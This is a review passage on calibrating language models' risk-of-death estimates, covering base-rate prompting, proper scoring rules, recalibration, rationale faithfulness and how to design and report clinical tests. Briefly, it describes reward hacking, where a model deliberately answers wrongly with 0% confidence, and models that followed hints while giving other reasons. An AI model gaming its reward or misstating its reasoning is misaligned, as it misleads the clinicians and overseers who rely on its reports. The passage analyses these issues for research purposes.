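Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, measured the effect of instructions about missing laboratory tests, not the base rate. They asked Qwen3 models of four sizes to estimate 500 coronary care patients' risk of dying in hospital, using laboratory tests from the first 48 hours. Doctors order some tests only when they are worried, so a missing test can be a good sign. The researchers tried an explicit instruction that explained this and a vague one that only asked the model to consider what the missing tests might mean.

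The researchers scored the answers by log loss, the average of −log(the probability given to what happened). Lower is better, and stating 50% for everyone scores 0.69. The last column adds 50 example patients with their outcomes, drawn at random so that deaths were as common among them as in reality.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | No instruction | Vague | Explicit | Explicit, 50 examples |
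|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 | 0.391 |
| 8 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| 14 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 | 0.515 |
| 32 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 | 0.477 |

The explicit instruction helped every model, but the vague one made the two largest models worse. Larger models tended to raise their risk estimates in response to the vague instruction. The explicit instruction may have helped partly by lowering estimates that were too high, whether or not the model used the pattern of missing tests properly.

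Supplying the base rate indirectly, through examples, is unreliable. The examples greatly improved the smallest model but erased most of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain from the instruction. Models given examples sometimes put a severely ill patient's risk of death near 100% when the patient survived. Even the best score in the table, 0.391, would be no better than a constant forecast if about 13% of the patients died, and worse if fewer did.

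Examples in a prompt can also convey the wrong base rate, as some did for depression and brain haemorrhage. An easy and useful experiment would be to ask a model for the same patients' risks with and without a sentence such as "About 13% of these patients die".

### Rewarding the right probability

Training can change the model itself. Patient records don't contain the correct percentages, but a developer can train the model with a proper scoring rule, which scores each forecast against the outcome so that stating the true probability earns the best average score.

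Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is one such rule. Suppose a patient's true risk of death is p and the model states q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the patient dies and q² if the patient survives, so on average it is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's forecast, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p. If the true risk is 20%, the average penalty is 0.16 for a forecast of 20%, 0.20 for 0%, and 0.32 for 60%. The squaring is essential because the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would average 0.20 for a forecast of 0% and 0.32 for the correct forecast of 20%, so training on it would teach the model to forecast 0%.

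The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this is not a proper scoring rule and should produce overconfidence. If one option is right 60% of the time, the model gets the highest average reward by choosing it every time, so its probability for that option rises towards 100%. Subtracting the probability that the model gave to its choice from the reward removes this incentive. If the model gives the same option a probability of 90%, the reward is 0.1 when the option is right and −0.9 when it is wrong. The average is −0.30, so training lowers the probability. At 60%, the average is zero and training stops lowering it.

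*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score, another proper rule, to train stated confidence. Llama 3 8B answered trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, and training changed only the rating. On new trivia questions, the calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

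Some of the improvement carried over to medicine. On MedQA, which was not part of the training, the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66, while accuracy stayed close to 51%. But the calibration error did not improve on a set of common-sense questions (0.282 before, 0.293 after).

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together. Their model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then states a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence:

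reward = correct − (q − correct)², where correct is 1 or 0

If the reward scored only the stated confidence, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With the combined reward, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

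The logarithmic score doesn't give this protection, because its penalties have no limit. A model that honestly reports 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero it would earn by deliberately answering wrongly with 0% confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the answer before training the confidence. A follow-up, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), demonstrates "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets. A forecast of death is safer in this respect, because the model has no influence over whether the patient dies.

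On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, Damani and colleagues' method reached a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary right-or-wrong training. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other question sets, the errors were 0.21 and 0.46, so the benefit carried over only partly, and 0.21 is still a large error.

### Training on what happened to patients

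These experiments trained confidence in answers, and *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) applied the idea to predicting what would happen to patients. The study split the notes from each of 702 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III at a random moment. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the earlier notes and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, receive a blood transfusion or die. It then used the later notes to label each answer yes or no.

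The model being trained, gpt-oss-120b, wrote four rationales for each question, each with a probability, and the logarithmic score of that probability determined the reward. Training updated only a small set of added parameters. The table shows the results on 500 questions from other patients.

| Forecast | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.699 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
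| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.799 | 0.040 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 0.795 | 0.042 | 0.146 |
| 24.8% for every question | 0.500 | – | 0.200 |

Before training, the model was barely better than the constant forecast. Training improved both ranking and calibration, whereas recalibration could have improved only calibration. After training, the model, which a hospital can run itself, performed about as well as GPT-5. Its tiny lead over GPT-5 is not meaningful, because the 500 questions, at about ten per admission, come from only about 50 admissions.

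The mixture of questions makes the results hard to apply to any one outcome. Some events are much more common than others, so a model can raise its AUROC by learning that transfusions are more frequent than dialysis, without distinguishing between patients. Its risk estimates could also be too high for death and too low for transfusion, yet look well calibrated when pooled. A hospital interested in mortality would need to test the trained model on mortality alone. Gemini's labels may also contain errors. Jang and colleagues, who also used a scoring rule to train TRIAGE, tested single outcomes with real labels.

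### What happens to the rationale

Recalibration corrects the number but leaves the written reasoning unchanged, so the two can contradict each other. If a rationale concludes that a patient is "more likely than not to die" and gives 60%, the formula for the 100 patients changes the number to 40%, but the doctor still reads that death is more likely than not. Recalibration would lower the estimate for the invented woman with pneumonia from 20% to 2.5%, while the text above it would still describe her failing circulation.

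After recalibration, a rationale can remain faithful about which findings raised the estimate, but it no longer fully explains how high the estimate is. If her raised lactate increased the stated risk, it also increases the corrected risk, because the formula preserves order. The size of the increase changes, however, so if the lactate moved the stated risk from 12% to 20%, it moves the corrected risk from 0.8% to 2.5%. The corrected risk also depends on a and b, which come from other patients' outcomes and don't appear in the rationale.

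Asking the model to write a new rationale for the corrected number would make matters worse, because the model would be justifying a figure that a formula had produced, and a convincing text would hide that. A model given a correct probability may still describe it incorrectly. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that pairing language models with statistical methods does not by itself fix their poor choice of words for likelihood. It would be more honest for a hospital to show both numbers: "The model estimated 20%. Among earlier patients here with that estimate, 2.5% died."

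Putting a base rate in the prompt avoids this mismatch because the model sees it before writing the reasoning or the number. However, the reasoning may still omit the base rate. In the examination experiments, models followed a hint about the answer but explained their choice only by the patient's symptoms. Similarly, a model told that 13% of patients die might lower its estimate but attribute the lower number to the patient's normal blood pressure.

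A model trained with a scoring rule also produces its reasoning and its number together, but the rule scores only the number. Turtel and colleagues say that their training encourages reasoning grounded in the record, but the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is grounded. As evidence, they report that Gemini compared 50 unlabelled pairs of replies and chose the trained model's reasoning 84% of the time. That result measures plausibility, and reasoning could become more detailed and persuasive without having any more influence on the probability.

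Damani and colleagues offer better evidence that the text contributes to calibration. When they told their trained model to skip the written analysis of its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model with ordinary training lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Some of the rise to 0.09 may be due to the unfamiliar format, since the model had always written the analysis during training. The comparison also shows only that writing an analysis helped on average, not that any particular reason in it changed the number.

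## How a sound test is designed and reported

Whichever correction a hospital chooses, it still has to test the result. Published tests are often little help to, for example, an intensive care unit that wants to know whether it can rely on a language model's stated risk of death. *CURA* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating clinical language models, reports that most studies that predict risk with such models concentrate on ranking patients by risk and pay little attention to calibration.

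### The outcome, the moment and the patients

The researchers first write down the outcome, the time horizon and the moment of prediction, for example "death from any cause before hospital discharge, predicted 24 hours after admission to intensive care". They put the same definition in the prompt because, if the outcome is ambiguous, the model may forecast something else, as GPT-5 probably did with "poor functional outcome" in Kumamoto. Fixing the moment of prediction keeps out later entries that already describe the outcome, as some of the day 5 records in Antalya did.

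The test should include every eligible patient admitted over a set period. If the researchers picked 100 patients who died and 100 who survived, the AUROC would be about the same, but the calibration results would be misleading. A model that correctly gave an average risk of 13% on the ward would seem to underestimate risk badly in a sample where half the patients died.

Exclusions can also change the base rate. Jang and colleagues removed 65 of the 38,803 stays in their sepsis dataset because the records contained no usable measurements. All 65 patients had the sepsis label, so this step removed 4% of the sepsis cases and lowered the base rate from 4.19% to 4.03%. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing methods of reading measurements, but a hospital would still need risk estimates for such patients.

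### How many patients a calibration curve needs

A calibration curve plots observed risk against stated risk. With few patients, chance alone can distort it substantially. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a formula that predicts deterioration in people with covid-19. Each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. They generated the outcomes from the formula's own risks, so the formula was perfectly calibrated. Even so, for patients with a stated risk below 5%, the curves showed observed risks from 0 to about 30%. At a stated risk of 90%, observed risks ranged from about 60% to 100%.

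The usual rule of thumb is based on the number of outcome events instead of the number of patients. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues give the rule as 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it to estimate the AUROC and calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve. Reaching 200 deaths takes about 1,540 patients in a unit where 13% die, and about 7,700 where 2.6% die.

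By this standard, several of the tests on stroke and brain haemorrhage were too small to establish calibration. There were 13 deaths in Haifa, 60 complications in Antalya and 86 deaths in Taiwan. Kumamoto had too few good outcomes, with 36 among 175 patients. The intensive care group from MIMIC-III, with over 400 deaths, and the group of second-year students in Huangshan, with about 530 positive screens, were large enough.

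Riley and colleagues consider the rule only a starting point and recommend a calculation for the particular model and setting. For the covid-19 formula, where 43% of patients were likely to deteriorate, they obtained these minimum sizes:

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Ratio of observed to predicted events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
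| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

A test can therefore be large enough to measure ranking but far too small to measure calibration. With 949 patients, the simulated calibration curves differed by about 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. With 200 events, they differed by 15 to 20 points. Narrowing the interval for the calibration slope to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and make the curve only slightly more precise.

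To calculate the sample size, researchers must guess how the stated risks will be distributed. The closer together the risks are, the more patients the test needs. For a conventional formula, researchers can take the distribution from the original publication. A language model with a new prompt has no such publication, so it makes particular sense to run a small pilot study, which Riley and colleagues suggest when information is lacking.

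### One locked prompt, several wordings and repeated runs

Researchers should choose the prompt using patients who are not in the test set and finalize it before the test begins. If they tried twelve prompts on the test patients and reported the best, part of its advantage over the others would be luck.

A locked prompt still tests only one wording, and doctors will use others. To measure how much wording matters, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, had nine models answer factual questions and asked for their confidence in each answer in seven ways. The versions varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or a percentage) and the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"), and some offered phrases such as "almost certain" instead of numbers. In one example, GPT-4o's confidence in a single answer ranged from 5% to 95%.

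Xia and colleagues compared five methods and found that stated confidence was the most sensitive to wording, although larger models were steadier. The comparison put stated confidence at a disadvantage because the other methods faced only milder changes, such as "answer the question" against "provide an answer to the question". Some of the variation may also come from converting phrases into numbers. The questions were not about patients' risks, so the size of the effect on risk estimates is unknown. A hospital can measure it by choosing a few wordings in advance, running each on the same patients and reporting how much the estimates change.

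Repeating the locked prompt measures how much the model's answers vary at random. The report should then give the Brier score for single replies, which a doctor who will see only one reply needs, as well as the score for their average. The averaged risk always scores at least as well as the single replies do on average. Say a patient who survives gets a risk of death of 10% in one run and 30% in another. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.05, but the averaged risk of 20% has a squared error of only 0.04. The difference of 0.01 is the variance between the runs.

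The researchers should also record whether the number or the rationale came first. Some models reason in hidden text before they reply, so a percentage at the top of the answer may follow pages of reasoning. For one analysis, Jang and colleagues switched off gpt-oss-120b's hidden reasoning so that the whole rationale would appear in the reply. Unless researchers switch off the hidden reasoning or save a copy of it, they may compare "number first" with "reasoning first" answers without knowing that the model reasoned first in both.

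### Scoring a handful of distinct values

Most scoring software is designed for predictions that vary smoothly, but the numbers that language models state do not. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B judge whether film reviews were positive and state its confidence. The model used only eight confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required discarding 39.7%, because the model's confidence values allowed no cut-off in between.

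Software that draws straight lines between the available cut-offs on a curve includes results for cut-offs that don't exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence methods on a curve of accuracy against the share of answers discarded. Agreement between repeated answers ranked first with straight lines but last with steps, which use only the available cut-offs.

The way a program counts ties can distort an AUROC just as badly. In the cohort of 100 patients, 252 of the 900 pairs were ties, and counting each as half a success gave an AUROC of 0.83. Counting them all as errors would give 0.69, and counting them all as successes would give 0.97.

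The expected calibration error (ECE) has a similar weakness, because a popular value such as 20% often sits exactly on the boundary between two groups. For example, a model might give a risk of 20% to 100 patients, of whom 30 die, and a risk of 25% to another 100, of whom 15 die. If the program puts 20% in the lower group, each group is wrong by 10 percentage points and the ECE is 0.10. If it puts 20% in the upper group, all 200 patients are in the same group, and the ECE is zero because the mean stated risk and the observed risk are both 22.5%.

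Dividing patients into ten equal-sized groups by predicted risk is arbitrary when many have the same prediction. gpt-oss-120b gave its most common value to 37% of the intensive care patients, so these patients would have to be split across several groups. It is simpler to list each common value with the number of patients who received it and the share who died, and to report the Brier score, which doesn't require grouping.

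Researchers with access to token probabilities can get finer numbers by averaging over the digits the model might have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues used this method on the film reviews and got 630 distinct values instead of eight. But across four datasets it raised the AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670 and barely changed the calibration error, so the main benefit of finer numbers is a wider choice of cut-offs.

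### Cases that the model has already seen

A model may have been trained on the test cases, a problem that *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out for radiology. This is most likely with published vignettes, because the case and its answer may appear on the same page. A model is less likely to have memorised what happened to one anonymous patient in a table of measurements. But many papers state the death rate in well-known databases, so a prompt that names MIMIC-III might let the model use a base rate that it would not have for an ordinary hospital.

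The best protection against memorisation is to test the model on unpublished records of patients admitted after its training data end. If that isn't possible, the researchers can compare its results on older and newer cases. Clearly worse results on the newer cases would suggest memorisation, although a change in the patients or their treatment could also cause the drop.

### Models that change and answers that never come

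A company can update or withdraw a commercial model. Jang and colleagues had this problem when reproducing an older method that used ChatGPT to describe the clinical variables. The original version was no longer available, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for two of the datasets. In that method, the model supplied only background descriptions. If a withdrawn model had produced the risk estimates, nobody could repeat the test, and a hospital using it would have to refit any recalibration formula.

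Researchers should record the exact model version and the dates of the queries, and keep every reply. Once the model is in use, the hospital can periodically rerun it on a fixed set of patient cases to detect changes. If the model is open-weight, the hospital can avoid such changes by storing a copy.

Some replies will contain no usable number, because the model refuses, gives a range or runs out of space. Leaving out these patients can make a model look better than it is. For example, when Palacios and colleagues left out the 40% of patients with type 2 diabetes about whom Cedar was least confident, its AUROC rose from 0.767 to 0.825. They did this openly to test whether Cedar could usefully decline some cases. If a model refused difficult cases, leaving them out would raise its AUROC in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

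Researchers should state in the plan how they will handle replies without a usable percentage. One reasonable rule is to ask once more and, if that fails, assign the base rate from earlier patients, so that every patient stays in the analysis. They should also report the number of failures. If they expect to lose patients, they need to recruit more. Riley and colleagues calculate that with 5% missing, the covid-19 test would need 999 patients instead of 949.

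### What to compare the model with

The test should compare the language model with a forecast that gives every patient the base rate among earlier patients, an established risk score, and a classifier trained on local records. Without these comparisons, a hospital could adopt percentages that are worse than the base rate alone, or no better than those from tools it already has. For conditions that tend to persist, the test should also include a forecast that repeats the patient's last recorded state.

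Every comparator needs the same patients and the same information as the language model. Jang and colleagues trained their specialised classifiers on batches with equal numbers of deaths and survivals. This suits a comparison of ranking, but it inflates the predicted risks, which would have to be corrected before a fair comparison of calibration.

A model that outperforms others on one outcome may not do so on another. Palacios and colleagues also ran Cedar on adults in MIMIC-IV, where it ranked patients better than every trained model for death within a year but worse than trained models for readmission and death in hospital.

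### What the reporting guidelines require

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems for medical research with language models. It covers tasks from summarising notes to forecasting outcomes. Researchers who follow it report the model's version and the last date of its training, the prompts and how they developed them, and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness. They also explain how they obtained any probabilities and cut-offs. If they evaluate a model on patient records, they give the number of patients and outcome events and, for commercial models, the date of the queries.

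These details would expose many of the problems above, but researchers often leave them out. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 studies of kidney disease and found that many omitted prompt details and few shared their code.

The checklist has gaps for studies of risk percentages. The version published in January 2025 has no item on calibration or on justifying the number of patients. Its item on results refers to a list of measures for generated text, such as relevance and accuracy, and that list does not apply to outcome forecasting. A study could therefore satisfy every item while reporting only an AUROC. Gallifant and colleagues plan regular updates, so later versions may differ.

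An older checklist, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), fills most of these gaps. It applies to prediction models of all kinds and covers the time horizon, the justification of the sample size, calibration, and confidence intervals for the results. It also requires researchers who balance rare and common outcomes in training to report whether they recalibrated afterwards. A study of stated risks should follow both checklists, but neither has an item on whether the rationale came before the number or whether it was faithful. Both also govern only reporting, so a poorly designed test can still meet every item.

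### Why a rubric cannot measure faithfulness

A rubric is a marking scheme for written reasoning. Jiang and colleagues review several, some of which medical schools designed for students and doctors:

| Instrument | What it scores |
|---|---|
| IDEA and its revision | How well a clinical note summarises the case, lists possible diagnoses, and explains the leading one and the alternatives |
| Script Concordance Test | Whether a new finding changes belief in a diagnosis as much as it does for a panel of experts |
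| HealthBench | Whether a reply meets criteria written by physicians, with negative marks for harmful content |
| MedR-Bench | Whether a model's reasoning matches reasoning taken from published case reports |

The Script Concordance Test comes closest to risk estimation. The review describes one experiment in which ten models took the test and too often chose the most extreme changes in belief.

The same three researchers have since drafted a broader scheme, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), with marks from 1 to 5 in seven areas: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, handling of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. They have not yet tested whether two raters would give the same marks. This is a concern because the two clinicians who rated the rationales from TRIAGE and other methods agreed moderately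 on helpfulness (an intraclass correlation of 0.61) but hardly at all on correctness (0.11). One of them gave 87.5% of the rationales the top mark for correctness, which left little room for agreement.

Even with perfect agreement, these marks would not measure faithfulness. Suppose two models write identical replies about the invented woman with pneumonia, citing her lactate and giving a 20% risk of death. When the researchers change the lactate to normal and ask again, the first model lowers the risk to 12% and the second still gives 20%. Only the first was using the lactate, but someone who reads only the original replies has to give both the same marks.

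An experiment by Jang and colleagues shows how much marks can depend on the writing. They calculated how much each measurement had contributed to a conventional neural network's predictions and printed the contributions as text. Three language models marked this text with IDEA and gave it an average of 4.0 out of 10. GPT-5.1 then rewrote the contributions as a clinical interpretation, and the average rose to 6.7, although the network, its predictions and the calculated contributions had not changed. The new text was probably more useful to a doctor, but GPT-5.1 had no further information about how the network worked.

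Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo accept this limit and say that testing faithfulness requires a separate experiment, in which researchers change the evidence or the reasoning and observe the output. They also caution in their review that a changed output does not by itself prove that the original explanation was faithful.

### The main studies by design

Of the studies in the table, only those of Jang and Palacios scored percentages against real outcomes and also tested the cited findings by intervention.

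| Study | Cases | Kind of number | Calibration reported | Rationale tested by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodman and colleagues | Vignettes | Verbalised probability | No, no outcomes | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Vignettes | Verbalised probability | No, no outcomes | No |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Examination questions | Stated confidence and token probability | Yes, for confidence | No rationale |
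| Gao and colleagues | Real patients | Verbalised and implicit probability | ECE | No |
| Brown and colleagues | Real patients | Stated confidence in a prediction | Brier score | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Real students | Verbalised probability | Intercept, slope, ECE, Brier score | No |
| Ay and colleagues | Real patients | Verbalised probability | Intercept, slope, Brier score | No |
| Kuo and colleagues | Real patients | Verbalised probability | No formal analysis | No |
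| Matsumoto and colleagues | Real patients | Verbalised probability | Scaled Brier score | No |
| Ferreira Santos and colleagues | Vignettes | Verbalised probability | No, no outcomes | No |
| Jang and colleagues | Real patients | Implicit probability after two rationales | ECE, Brier score | Yes, erased cited measurements |
| Palacios and colleagues | Real patients | Verbalised probability, partly averaged over runs | Brier score | Yes, hid cited values |
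| Afolabi and colleagues | Examination questions | None, only an answer | No | Yes, removed quoted passages and added hints |
| *MedJev* | Real patients | Implicit probability | ECE | No rationale |
| Turtel and colleagues | Real patients | Verbalised probability | ECE, Brier score | No |
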